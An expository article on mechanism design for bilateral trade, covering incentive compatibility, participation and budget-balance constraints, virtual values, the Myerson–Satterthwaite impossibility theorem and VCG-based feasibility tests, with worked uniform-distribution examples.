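# First-best and second-best allocation with private values, voluntary participation and a balanced budget

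## The allocation problem and its constraints

Mechanism design studies how to choose the rules under which people trade, bid or vote. The first-best allocation is the one that creates the most total value when everybody's preferences are known. The second-best allocation is the best one achievable when preferences are private, people can refuse to take part, and no outside money is available. The smallest problem in which the two differ has one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. The object is worth s to the seller, who owns it, and b to the buyer. If they trade at a price p, the seller gains p − s and the buyer gains b − p. Their total gain is b − s at any price, so they should trade exactly when b exceeds s, and any price between s and b gives both a gain.

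However, only the seller knows s, and only the buyer knows b. Suppose a coordinator asks both for their values, transfers the object if the buyer's report is higher, and sets the price halfway between the reports. Honest reports would produce every worthwhile trade, but neither side has reason to give them. For example, suppose the object is worth nothing to the seller, who expects the buyer to be honest and thinks b is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Reporting 0 earns the seller half of b, which is 1/4 on average. Reporting 1/3 loses the sale when b is below 1/3 but otherwise raises the price by 1/6, so the seller earns 1/3 on average. By the same arithmetic, a buyer with value 1 who faces an honest seller does best to report 2/3.

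Nearly every seller and buyer is tempted to misstate their value. In *Popular information* (2007), a plain-language account of that year's economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains why with the sale of a piano. A seller who exaggerates slightly loses only the sales in which the buyer's offer barely exceeded the seller's value, which would have brought almost no gain, and gets a higher price on all the others. So the seller overstates, the buyer understates, and pairs with b only a little above s fail to trade. Letting one party make a take-it-or-leave-it offer does not help, because a seller will ask for more than s, and a buyer whose value lies between s and that price will decline.

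### Types, priors and the first-best benchmark

An agent's type is its privately known value or cost, denoted s for the seller and b for the buyer. The prior is the commonly known probability distribution from which a type is drawn. The seller's value has distribution F_S and density f_S, and the buyer's has F_B and f_B. The two values are independent, so knowing one's own value gives no information about the other's. Values are also private, meaning that learning what the other party knows would not change what the object is worth to either of them.

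Utility is linear in money. Each agent's payoff is its value from the allocation plus any money it receives or minus any money it pays, and agents care only about their expected payoff. This rules out risk aversion and any effect of wealth on how much an agent values the object. Payments move gains from one agent to another without changing their sum, so an allocation is efficient exactly when it maximises the sum of the agents' values. Krishna and Perry (1998) state this condition for any finite set of alternatives in *Efficient Mechanism Design*.

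The gains from trade are b − s when trade occurs and zero otherwise. If q(s,b) is the probability of trade when the values are s and b, the expected gains are the average of (b − s)q(s,b) over the two priors. The first best sets q to 1 when b exceeds s and to 0 when b is less than s. The second best is the q with the highest expected gains among those that some payment scheme can support under the constraints below. Much of the literature calls the first best "ex post efficient".

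The standard example takes s and b to be independent and uniform on [0,1]. First-best trade occurs when b exceeds s, which by symmetry has probability 1/2. When b exceeds s, the average difference is 1/3. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) calculate this average in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, when they apply their general results to this example. First-best expected gains are therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Direct integration gives the same result, since the expected gain for a given b is b²/2, and the average of b²/2 over [0,1] is 1/6.

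### Direct mechanisms and the revelation principle

A designer could have the two parties haggle, exchange sealed bids, or make alternating offers against a deadline, and there are too many such procedures to check one at a time. A direct mechanism is much simpler, because the agents only report their types. A fixed rule then turns the reports into a probability of trade q(s,b) and a payment x(s,b) from buyer to seller, which may be due even when the object is not traded.

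By the revelation principle, the designer loses nothing by considering only direct mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by misreporting while the others are honest. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a coordinator could collect the two agents' values in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. If an agent could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if it had the false value, so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. Therefore, if no truthful direct mechanism reaches the first best, no bargaining procedure does either.

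Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, several economists independently extended it to agents with probabilistic beliefs, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to the same prize. The Academy also notes that the principle guarantees one good equilibrium but does not rule out other, possibly much worse, equilibria in the same mechanism.

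### Truthful reporting

Write U_S(s) for what a seller of type s expects from honest reporting, averaging over the buyer's value, and U_B(b) for the buyer's counterpart:

U_S(s) = E_b[x(s,b) − s·q(s,b)]

U_B(b) = E_s[b·q(s,b) − x(s,b)]

Bayesian incentive compatibility means that each agent maximizes their expected payoff by reporting truthfully when the others do the same. For the seller, U_S(s) must be at least E_b[x(s′,b) − s·q(s′,b)] for every true value s and every false report s′. The buyer's condition has the same form.

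Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility is the stricter demand that truthful reporting be each agent's best choice whatever the others report. The seller's inequality must then hold for each b separately:

x(s,b) − s·q(s,b) ≥ x(s′,b) − s·q(s′,b)

Averaging the dominant-strategy condition over b gives the Bayesian condition, so every dominant-strategy mechanism is also a Bayesian one. The stricter condition is useful in practice because an agent need not know the prior or trust the others to be honest, but it leaves the designer fewer mechanisms to choose from. A fixed price of 1/2, with trade when both sides accept it, satisfies the stricter condition because no report can change the price. However, it prevents trade between a seller who values the good at 0.6 and a buyer who values it at 0.9.

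### Who can walk away, and when

A seller who stays out keeps the object, and a buyer who stays out keeps their money. Both outcomes count as a gain of zero. Participation is voluntary if no agent expects a gain below zero, and that expectation depends on what the agent already knows.

Under ex ante participation, the agents decide whether to take part before they learn their own types, and they cannot withdraw afterwards. For example, two firms might sign a supply contract before either knows its costs. Only the average of U_S(s) over all seller types and the average of U_B(b) over all buyer types must be non-negative. Under interim participation, each agent can refuse after learning its own value but before learning the other's, and must accept the outcome if it joins, so U_S(s) and U_B(b) must be non-negative for every type. Under ex post participation, either agent can withdraw even after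 the outcome and payments are known, so x(s,b) − s·q(s,b) and b·q(s,b) − x(s,b) must be non-negative for every pair of values.

Adding a fee to the fixed price shows how the three participation constraints differ. In the uniform example, suppose the price stays at 1/2 but the buyer must pay the seller 0.05 to take part, whether or not they trade. A buyer who does not yet know b expects to gain 0.0625 from the chance to trade, which is more than the fee, and so agrees to take part. A buyer who knows that b is 0.55 expects to gain only 0.025 and stays out if the rules permit it, as does every buyer with b below 0.6. A buyer with b = 0.9 expects to gain 0.2 and takes part, but if the seller's value turns out to be above 1/2, there is no trade and the buyer loses the fee. If the rules let this buyer withdraw at that point, the buyer would do so.

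Ex post participation implies interim participation, which implies ex ante participation. Myerson and Satterthwaite adopt the interim constraint and explicitly do not require the ex post one. This makes their impossibility result stronger, because any mechanism that satisfied the ex post constraint would also satisfy the interim one. The labels are not used consistently. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, for example, calls interim constraints "ex ante", so it is safer to check which values the average is taken over. Setting the outside option to zero is a simplification. Krishna and Perry let it vary with the agent's type, as it would for a producer whose alternative to taking part depends on its own costs.

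### Where the money comes from

Exact budget balance means that, for every set of reports, payments sum to zero, or to the project's cost when the agents are paying for a project. In the two-person problem, the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, which is why a single payment x(s,b) was enough above.

If a broker stands between the buyer and the seller, the buyer's payment can differ from the seller's receipt. The no-deficit condition then requires only that the mechanism need no outside money. It can hold for every set of reports, so that the broker never pays out more than comes in, or only on average, which suits a broker who handles many trades and can cover a loss on one with the profit from another. Either version allows a surplus, but the traders lose whatever the broker keeps. The broker cannot always return the surplus, because an agent whose refund depends on its own report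 has a new reason to misreport.

### How the problem took shape

*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) starts from Abba Lerner's proposal that a state agency trade in imperfectly competitive markets to restore efficiency. The agency would need honest supply and demand schedules to find the right price, but traders would misstate them to move the price in their favor. Vickrey found payments that remove this incentive. For each successive unit, a supplier receives the price that would have cleared the market had that supplier stopped at that unit, and buyers pay prices set by the same rule. Suppliers then receive more in total than buyers pay, and public funds have to cover the difference. Since raising public money has its own costs, Vickrey thought it "highly doubtful" that the full scheme could ever be justified. The modifications Vickrey considered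 either brought back the incentive to misreport or required outside knowledge of the equilibrium price.

In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found payments of the same kind for shared projects. The group builds when the reported values add up to more than the cost, and each member then pays the cost minus the sum of the others' reports. Honesty is a dominant strategy, but the payments need not cover the cost. If two people have values of 0.8 and 0.7 and the project costs 1, they pay 0.3 and 0.2, which is half the cost. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, studied a version in which people report their values net of their share of the cost, and each receives a subsidy equal to the sum of the others' reports. With n people, the subsidies add up to n − 1 times the project's total net value.

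Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that Groves' family contains every mechanism that combines dominant strategies with efficient decisions. Their proof assumed a very wide range of possible preferences. Holmstrom (1979) extended the result to convex domains, which include an interval of values such as [0,1]. A designer who wants both dominant strategies and efficient decisions must therefore balance the budget with a Groves mechanism. This is usually impossible, though it can be done in special cases such as certain quadratic utilities.

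In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, and Kenneth Arrow, working independently, replaced dominant strategies with the weaker requirement of Bayesian incentive compatibility. They obtained efficient decisions with exact budget balance through what is now called the expected-externality mechanism, but participation remained unsettled. In a companion chapter, *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet gave a numerical example in which ex post participation fails because one player ends up 13 units below the status quo after both have told the truth. About interim participation, they wrote that "it is even difficult to make some conjecture".

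Laffont and Maskin (1979), in *A differentiable approach to expected utility maximizing mechanisms*, showed that efficiency and voluntary participation can be incompatible in a broad class of public-goods problems. Their argument requires the efficient decision to change smoothly with the agents' types, as the size of a park can. It does not cover the sale of a single object, where the efficient decision jumps from no trade to trade as the buyer's value b passes the seller's value s. For this case, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that when the two ranges of possible values overlap and have positive density throughout, no mechanism that is Bayesian incentive-compatible, satisfies interim participation and receives no outside subsidy reaches the first best. They also showed how to compute the second best for a wide class of priors.

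## Reducing the constraints to one budget inequality

A trading rule q is feasible if some payment scheme x, combined with q, meets the incentive, participation and budget constraints. Myerson and Satterthwaite's first theorem replaces these constraints with two conditions on q alone, so a designer can check feasibility without searching for x. One condition concerns how the chance of trade varies with each agent's type, and the other concerns the money that trade makes available.

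The theorem assumes that the seller's value is drawn from an interval with highest point s_max and the buyer's from an interval with lowest point b_min, each with a density that is continuous and positive on its interval. In the uniform example, s_max is 1 and b_min is 0. The seller's interim trade probability, Q_S(s), is the probability that a seller with value s trades, averaged over the buyer's value. The buyer's, Q_B(b), is the probability that a buyer with value b trades, averaged over the seller's value.

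### From honest reporting to information rents

Take two seller types, s and a higher value s′. A seller of type s who reports s′ gets the same expected payment as type s′ and gives up the object equally often, but each sale costs this seller s instead of s′. The lie therefore yields U_S(s′) plus (s′ − s)Q_S(s′), and honesty must yield at least as much:

U_S(s) ≥ U_S(s′) + (s′ − s)Q_S(s′)

Type s′ must not gain by reporting s either:

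U_S(s′) ≥ U_S(s) − (s′ − s)Q_S(s)

Together, the two inequalities put bounds on the difference in utility:

(s′ − s)Q_S(s) ≥ U_S(s) − U_S(s′) ≥ (s′ − s)Q_S(s′)

It follows that Q_S(s) is at least Q_S(s′), so a seller with a higher value cannot trade more often on average. The same argument for a buyer with values b < b′ gives

(b′ − b)Q_B(b) ≤ U_B(b′) − U_B(b) ≤ (b′ − b)Q_B(b′)

and a buyer with a higher value cannot trade less often.

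Now divide each chain of inequalities by the gap between the two types and let the gap shrink. The upper and lower bounds converge wherever the trade probability is continuous, and a monotone function has too few jumps to affect an integral. The slope of U_S is therefore −Q_S(s), and the slope of U_B is Q_B(b). Adding up the slopes gives each type's utility:

U_S(s) = U_S(s_max) + ∫ Q_S(t) dt, for t from s to s_max

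U_B(b) = U_B(b_min) + ∫ Q_B(t) dt, for t from b_min to b

Neither integral can be negative, so the worst-off types are the seller with value s_max and the buyer with value b_min. If these two are willing to take part, everyone else is too.

The integral is the type's information rent, the expected utility that the mechanism must leave to this type so that it does not gain by misreporting. A buyer's rent depends on how often buyers with lower values trade, because those are the buyers it could imitate. In the uniform example with a fixed price of 1/2, every buyer with a value above 1/2 trades with probability 1/2, so a buyer with value 0.9 has a rent of 1/2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.2. Direct calculation gives the same result, since this buyer gains 0.4 whenever the seller accepts the price, which happens with probability 1/2.

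### Payoff equivalence

Payments enter the two utility formulas only through the constants U_S(s_max) and U_B(b_min). This implies payoff equivalence: if two incentive-compatible mechanisms have the same q, switching from one to the other changes every buyer type's expected utility by the same amount, and every seller type's by another common amount. For instance, haggling and sealed bidding give every type the same expected utility if they lead to the same trades and leave the worst-off types equally well off. Expected payments are also the same up to a constant, since a buyer's expected payment is b·Q_B(b) − U_B(b).

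Krishna and Perry prove payoff equivalence for any finite number of alternatives, where an agent's type lists the agent's value for each one. They join two types by a straight line and add up the changes in utility along it, weighting the change in each alternative's value by the probability of that alternative. The set of possible types must be convex so that the line stays inside it. The mechanism need not be smooth, so the result covers auctions and bilateral trade.

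### Virtual values and virtual costs

When the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, payments cancel out, and the two expected utilities add up to the expected gains, E[(b − s)q(s,b)]. The remaining step is to average the information rents. Trade with a buyer of type t adds to the rent of every buyer with a higher value, and these buyers are a share 1 − F_B(t) of the total. Trade with a seller of type t adds to the rent of every seller with a lower value, a share F_S(t). Integration by parts makes this precise:

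E[U_B(b)] = U_B(b_min) + ∫ (1 − F_B(t))Q_B(t) dt

E[U_S(s)] = U_S(s_max) + ∫ F_S(t)Q_S(t) dt

Multiplying and dividing by the densities turns both integrals into expectations over the two priors. Subtracting them from the expected gains leaves

U_S(s_max) + U_B(b_min) = E[(φ(b) − ψ(s))·q(s,b)]

where

φ(b) = b − (1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) is the buyer's virtual value, and

ψ(s) = s + F_S(s)/f_S(s) is the seller's virtual cost.

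The buyer's correction arises because letting buyers with values near b trade slightly more often has an effect beyond those trades. Each extra trade is worth b to the buyer, but all buyers with higher values can now gain more by imitating type b, so their rents must rise. The numerator 1 − F_B(b) is the fraction of buyers with values above b. The density f_B(b) is in the denominator because the same increase in rents brings more extra trades when buyers near b are common. The highest-value buyer's virtual value equals the true value because no buyer has a higher value.

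The seller's correction has the opposite sign. A seller with a low value can imitate one with a higher value to get a better price, so more trade with type s raises the rents of the share F_S(s) of sellers with values below s. Only the lowest-value seller's virtual cost equals the true value.

In the uniform example, φ(b) = 2b − 1 and ψ(s) = 2s. A trade between a seller with value 0.3 and a buyer with value 0.6 creates a gain of 0.3. However, the buyer's virtual value is 0.2 and the seller's virtual cost is 0.6, so the trade reduces the budget surplus by 0.4 once the rents of other types are counted.

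### The implementability condition

Write Λ(q) for E[(φ(b) − ψ(s))·q(s,b)]. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem states that a payment scheme can make q incentive-compatible and acceptable to every type, with no outside money, exactly when

- Q_S is weakly decreasing and Q_B is weakly increasing, and
- Λ(q) ≥ 0.

Both conditions are necessary. Honest reporting implies the first. The second holds because Λ(q) equals the sum of the worst-off types' utilities, neither of which can be negative if participation is voluntary. With a broker, the expected gains also include the broker's expected surplus, so Λ(q) equals that surplus plus the worst-off types' utilities. Λ(q) is therefore the largest expected surplus a broker could collect while carrying out q.

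To show that the conditions are also sufficient, one can choose payments that leave the worst-off types with exactly zero. Let a buyer who reports b pay P(b), and let a seller who reports s receive R(s):

P(b) = b·Q_B(b) − ∫ Q_B(t) dt, for t from b_min to b

R(s) = s·Q_S(s) + ∫ Q_S(t) dt, for t from s to s_max

A buyer with value b who reports a lower value r loses the integral of Q_B(t) − Q_B(r) from r to b, which is non-negative because Q_B is increasing. Reporting too high a value also brings no gain, and the seller's case is symmetric. The broker's average receipts exceed its average payouts by E[P(b)] − E[R(s)] = Λ(q), so it has no expected deficit if Λ(q) is at least zero. These payments balance only on average, but an adjustment described below makes them balance for every pair of reports.

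The inequality E[P(b)] ≥ E[R(s)] involves no densities. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for all independent priors on [0,1], a rule is feasible exactly when it satisfies this inequality and the monotonicity conditions, even if some values have positive probability and others cannot occur.

For the uniform example, the budget inequality becomes

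0 ≤ E[(2b − 1 − 2s)q] = 2E[(b − s − 1/2)q]

Dividing by the probability of trade shows that b must exceed s by at least 1/2 on average when trade occurs. Under the first best, the average difference is 1/3, so the first best cannot be achieved here. By the revelation principle, the same bound applies to any bargaining rules that let either trader refuse to take part.

The requirement applies to the average difference, so some pairs with nearly equal values can still trade. At a fixed price of 1/2, a seller with value 0.49 sells to a buyer with value 0.51. The buyers who trade have an average value of 3/4 and the sellers an average of 1/4, so the average difference is exactly 1/2. Λ(q) is therefore zero, and the fixed price leaves no surplus to finance further trade.

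### Finitely many types

With finitely many types, the inequalities between neighbouring types still hold, but the gaps between values cannot shrink to zero. Let the buyer's possible values be b_1 < b_2 < … < b_L. The utility of type b_(k+1) must exceed that of type b_k by at least (b_(k+1) − b_k)Q_B(b_k) and at most (b_(k+1) − b_k)Q_B(b_(k+1)). The allocation sets only a range for each difference in utility, so payoff equivalence no longer holds exactly. A designer who wants to save money chooses the lower end of every range.

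Liu, Qin and Wang (2026), in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets*, show that this choice leads to the following virtual values and costs:

φ(b_k) = b_k − (b_(k+1) − b_k)·Pr(b > b_k)/Pr(b = b_k), with φ(b_L) = b_L

ψ(s_k) = s_k + (s_k − s_(k−1))·Pr(s < s_k)/Pr(s = s_k), with ψ(s_1) = s_1

The gap to the next value now appears in the formulas because it determines how much the neighbouring type gains from each trade obtained by imitation. As the grid becomes finer, the gap divided by the probability approaches one over the density, so the formulas approach the continuous ones. Λ(q) is again the average of φ(b) − ψ(s) over the trades that take place, and q is feasible exactly when the interim trade probabilities are monotone and Λ(q) is at least zero. Checking neighbouring types is enough because, when trade probabilities are monotone, the inequalities for neighbouring types add up to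 rule out larger lies.

For example, let the seller's value be 0 or 2 and the buyer's value 1 or 3, all equally likely. The virtual values are φ(1) = −1 and φ(3) = 3, and the virtual costs are ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(2) = 4. In the first best, every pair trades except the seller with value 2 and the buyer with value 1. The three pairs that trade contribute 3, −1 and −1, each with probability 1/4, so Λ(q) = 1/4. This is positive, so the first best is feasible. The impossibility theorem does not apply here because it assumes positive density throughout both ranges.

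Now suppose that the seller's value is 0 with probability 3/4 and the buyer's is 3 with probability 3/4. Expected gains rise from 5/4 to 33/16, but the minimum information rents rise from 1 to 36/16, because each agent is now more likely to be of the type that profits from imitation. Λ(q) falls to −3/16, so the first best would need a subsidy of 3/16.

### Why exact balance costs nothing

Börgers and Norman (2005), in *A Note on Budget Balance under Interim Participation Constraints*, prove that exact budget balance is equivalent to the absence of an expected deficit when types are independent and agents decide whether to participate at the interim stage, although exact balance looks much more demanding. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) explains that if the budget balances on average, trade creates enough value to cover the information rents of all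 types, and the surplus only has to be redistributed.

Bei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets*, give a construction for any number n ≥ 2 of agents. Let m_i be the net payment that agent i expects to make after reporting its type. If the mechanism has an expected surplus, the designer first returns it to one agent as a lump sum. This refund does not depend on any report, so it gives nobody a new reason to lie. The averages of the m_i now add up to zero.

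Each agent i then pays m_i minus 1/(n − 1) times the amount by which the other agents' total payments exceed the sum of their averages. An agent who expects the others to be honest expects this adjustment to be zero whatever it reports, so its incentives and expected utility do not change. In the sum of all payments, each agent's deviation from its average appears once with weight 1 and n − 1 times with weight −1/(n − 1), so the deviations cancel and total payments are zero for every set of reports.

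With one buyer and one seller, and with Λ(q) = 0 so that there is no surplus to return, the construction gives the single payment

x(s,b) = P(b) + R(s) − E[P(b)]

The fixed-price rule in the uniform example provides a simple illustration. A buyer reporting at least 1/2 has P(b) = 1/4, a seller reporting at most 1/2 has R(s) = 1/4, and both functions are zero otherwise. If a broker used these payments directly, the budget would balance on average but not every time:

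| Who accepts a price of 1/2 | Buyer pays broker | Seller gets from broker | Broker's balance | Exactly balanced payment x | Ordinary fixed-price payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Buyer only | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Seller only | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/8 | 0 |

All three payment schemes lead to the same trades and give every type the same expected utility. For example, a buyer who accepts the price pays 1/4 on average under each scheme. The exactly balanced payment moves the broker's gains and losses onto the traders, who do not mind because they care only about expected payoffs. Börgers and Norman accordingly interpret the equivalence in terms of efficient risk allocation.

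The adjustment preserves averages but not the stricter constraints. In the table, a buyer with value 0.3 who faces a willing seller pays 1/8 and receives nothing, which violates ex post participation. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility also fails, because a buyer with value 0.6 who knew the seller would refuse could save 1/4 by reporting a value below 1/2. The ordinary fixed price avoids both problems, but the general construction does not guarantee a payment scheme that does.

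The construction also requires the values to be independent, as Bei and colleagues note. If they are correlated, the seller's deviation from its average payment may not average to zero given a buyer's own value, so the adjustment can change that buyer's expected utility.

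## Testing whether the first best can be reached

For one buyer and one seller, we can test whether the first best is feasible by setting q to the first-best rule and checking the sign of Λ(q) in the budget inequality. A more general test works for any number of agents and any finite set of alternatives, and it needs no virtual values. It uses the VCG (Vickrey-Clarke-Groves) mechanism, an efficient rule in which each agent pays an amount equal to the harm its report does to the others. If suitably adjusted VCG payments do not cover costs on average, no other efficient mechanism with voluntary participation can cover them either.

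Makowski and Mezzetti (1994), in *Bayesian and Weakly Robust First Best Mechanisms*, characterised the Bayesian mechanisms that combine efficiency, interim participation and exact budget balance. Kosenok and Severinov (2002), in *Individually Rational, Balanced-Budget Bayesian Mechanisms and the Informed Principal Problem*, explain that such a mechanism exists exactly when the expected deficit of a Groves mechanism is no larger than the total fees agents would pay to take part in it. Krishna and Perry, and Williams (1999) in *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms*, extended the result to agents with private values for several alternatives at once. The version below is Krishna and Perry's.

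### How the test works

Let t be the list of all agents' types and t_−i the same list without agent i. Write W(t) for the total value of the efficient allocation, W_−i(t) for the part of it that goes to agents other than i, and o_i(t_i) for what agent i gets by staying out. The designer first finds each agent's worst-off type z_i, which is the type that minimises

E[W(z_i, t_−i)] − o_i(z_i)

where the average is over the other agents' types. This type has a good outside option but adds little to the total value. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, call it the critical type, and show that it can lie in the middle of the range when agents trade more than one asset.

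Each agent then pays the VCG payment measured from its worst-off type:

p_i(t) = W(z_i, t_−i) − W_−i(t) − o_i(z_i)

Subtracting this payment from the agent's own value for the allocation gives its utility:

W(t) − W(z_i, t_−i) + o_i(z_i)

Only the first term depends on what agent i reports, and an honest report maximizes it whatever the others report, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. An agent of type z_i gets exactly o_i(z_i), and z_i is chosen so that every other type expects at least its own outside option. The first best is feasible exactly when the expected payments add up to at least zero, or to at least the expected cost if the agents are paying for a project.

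For example, suppose a company wants to give a machine to whichever of two divisions values it more. The divisions' values are independent and uniform on [0,1], and a division that stays out gets nothing. The worst-off type of each division has value 0. The division that gets the machine pays the other's value, and the other pays nothing. The company therefore collects the lower of the two values, which is 1/3 on average, so the first best passes the test. Krishna and Perry prove that the first best passes whenever values are non-negative and every agent's outside option is zero.

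### Why the test is conclusive

Suppose some other efficient mechanism is incentive compatible and acceptable to every type. By payoff equivalence, agent i's expected utility equals the VCG utility plus a constant that is the same for all of the agent's types. The constant cannot be negative, because type z_i gets only its outside option under VCG and would refuse anything less. Every type therefore gets at least its VCG utility and, since the allocation is the same, pays no more in expectation than under VCG. If the VCG mechanism runs an expected deficit, so does every other such mechanism.

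This argument covers every Bayesian mechanism, even though the VCG mechanism satisfies the stricter dominant-strategy condition. A designer therefore cannot collect more money on average by giving up dominant strategies. Williams reaches the same conclusion differently, by showing that every efficient Bayesian mechanism gives agents the same expected utility as some Groves mechanism.

For the other direction, suppose the VCG mechanism has an expected surplus. The adjustment from the previous section could return this money and balance the budget exactly, but Krishna and Perry use the expected-externality mechanism of Arrow and of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. Each agent receives the value that the others can expect from the efficient allocation, given the agent's own report. Each agent also pays 1/(n − 1) of what every other agent receives in this way, where n is the number of agents. Payments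 then sum to zero for every set of reports. Honesty is optimal if the others are honest, because an agent's expected utility is the expected total value minus a constant that its report cannot change.

The expected-externality mechanism may leave some types worse off than if they stayed out, but lump-sum transfers can correct this when the VCG mechanism runs an expected surplus. The designer picks transfers that add up to zero and bring every agent but one to its VCG utility. The remaining agent then gets its VCG utility plus the whole expected surplus, so every type is willing to take part.

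In the machine example, if the first division's value is t_1, the second gets the machine when its value t_2 is higher, which is worth (1 − t_1²)/2 to it on average. The same calculation applies in reverse, so the first division's net payment to the second is

(1 − t_2²)/2 − (1 − t_1²)/2 = (t_1² − t_2²)/2

A division with value t expects t²/2 + 1/6 from this mechanism, compared with t²/2 under VCG. The mechanism returns the surplus of 1/3 equally to the two divisions, and both would join without any further lump sum.

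### One buyer and one seller

Now suppose one of the two parties already owns the object. The efficient allocation is the same as for the machine, but the owner's outside option is its own value s instead of zero. We can keep both outside options at zero by letting W stand for the gains from trade.

Suppose first that both values range over [0,1]. The worst-off seller has value 1 and the worst-off buyer has value 0, since neither can expect to gain from trade. When b exceeds s, the buyer pays s and the seller receives b under the VCG payments. Each trader gains b − s, but the trade creates only b − s in total, so outside money has to cover a deficit equal to the whole gain from trade.

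According to McAfee's (2007) summary of the theorem in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, the two sides' information rents under efficiency together exceed the total gains. The deficit arises in every trade, so no choice of priors on this range can remove it. Figueroa and Skreta point out that a surplus for every set of types would equally show that the first best can be reached. If some sets of types give a surplus and others a deficit, the outcome depends on how likely each set is.

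The average deficit has a simple formula. For any number t, the chance that t lies between s and b is the chance that s is below t multiplied by the chance that b is above t, which is F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)) when the values are independent. The gain b − s is the length of the interval between the two values, so its average is the integral of this probability over all t:

expected first-best gains = ∫ (1 − F_B(t))F_S(t) dt

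In the uniform example, the integral of (1 − t)t from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so the first best needs an average subsidy of 1/6. The budget inequality implies the same subsidy, since Λ(q) is −1/6 for the first-best rule.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

If the two ranges differ, the worst-off buyer may sometimes trade, and so may the worst-off seller. Let the seller's values run from s_min to s_max and the buyer's from b_min to b_max. The buyer now pays the larger of s and b_min, because the buyer with value b_min would also have traded with any seller whose value is below b_min. The seller receives the smaller of b and s_max. If b_min is below s_max, the deficit in each trade is the length of the part of the interval from b_min to s_max that lies between s and b. Its average is the same integral as before, restricted to this interval:

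subsidy = ∫ (1 − F_B(t))F_S(t) dt, for t from b_min to s_max

The integrand is zero below the seller's range and above the buyer's, so only the overlap between the two ranges contributes to the integral. Inside the overlap, the integrand is positive because some sellers have values below t and some buyers have values above it.

The first best therefore requires outside money whenever the two values are independent, each has positive density throughout its interval, and the interiors of the intervals overlap. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove this impossibility theorem and also show that the integral above is the smallest lump-sum subsidy that would make the first best possible.

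Suppose that the seller's value is still uniform on [0,1], but that the buyer's is uniform on [1/2, 3/2]. The overlap runs from 1/2 to 1, and the subsidy is

∫ (3/2 − t)t dt = 13/48, for t from 1/2 to 1

First-best gains are 25/48, so the subsidy is now about half of the gains.

The fee version of the test shows where the other half comes from. A Groves mechanism that gives each trader the full gain b − s runs an expected deficit of 25/48. A buyer with value 1/2 expects to gain 1/8 by trading with sellers whose values are below 1/2, so all buyers would pay a fee of 1/8 to take part. A seller with value 1 also expects to gain 1/8, by trading with buyers whose values are above 1, so all sellers would pay the same fee. Together the fees raise 12/48, leaving an expected deficit of 13/48.

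Moving the buyer's range further up gives the following figures:

| Buyer's range | First-best gains | Subsidy needed | Subsidy as a share of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 100% |
| 1/4 to 5/4 | 0.320 | 0.258 | 80% |
| 1/2 to 3/2 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 52% |
| 3/4 to 7/4 | 0.753 | 0.190 | 25% |
| 1 to 2 | 1.000 | 0 | 0% |

The subsidy rises at first, because trade becomes more frequent and most trades still need support. It then falls, because even the worst-off types gain more and more from taking part and can pay higher fees. In the last row the ranges touch only at 1, and every buyer and seller accepts a price of 1.

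### What goes wrong with exact budget balance

The expected-externality mechanism is efficient and balances the budget exactly, so in bilateral trade it must violate participation. The uniform example shows which types refuse. The efficient allocation is the one from the machine example, so the buyer's payment to the seller has the same form:

x(s,b) = (b² − s²)/2 + c

The first part makes each trader take account of the other. By reporting b, the buyer takes the object from all sellers with values below b, who lose b²/2 on average. The constant c only divides the gains between the two sides. A buyer with value b and a seller with value s expect

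U_B(b) = b²/2 + 1/6 − c

U_S(s) = (1 − s)²/2 − 1/3 + c

With c = 1/4, each side gets half of the expected gains, which is 1/12. A buyer with value b expects a payoff of b²/2 − 1/12, which is negative when b is below about 0.41. Sellers with values above about 0.59 also expect a loss. For instance, a buyer with value 0.3 who meets a seller with value 0.5 pays 0.17 and gets no object. If each trader decides whether to take part expecting the other to do so, both accept only about 35% of the time.

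Changing c cannot solve the problem. All buyers take part only if c is at most 1/6, and all sellers only if c is at least 1/3. The gap of 1/6 equals the subsidy that the theorem requires. An agency could get everyone to take part by charging buyers (b² − s²)/2 + 1/6 and paying sellers (b² − s²)/2 + 1/3, but it would lose exactly 1/6 each time, whatever the reports.

If traders decided whether to participate before learning their values, the original mechanism with c = 1/4 would work without a subsidy, because each side would then expect to gain 1/12. The conflict in this example therefore comes from letting traders refuse after they learn their values.

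### How large a reserve the subsidy requires

With an outside subsidy, the VCG mechanism reaches the first best (Babaioff, Nisan and Shaulker, 2026, *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade*). But a clearing house or public agency with a limited budget also needs to know how much it could lose on a single trade. *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) studies how to limit this loss without giving up efficiency.

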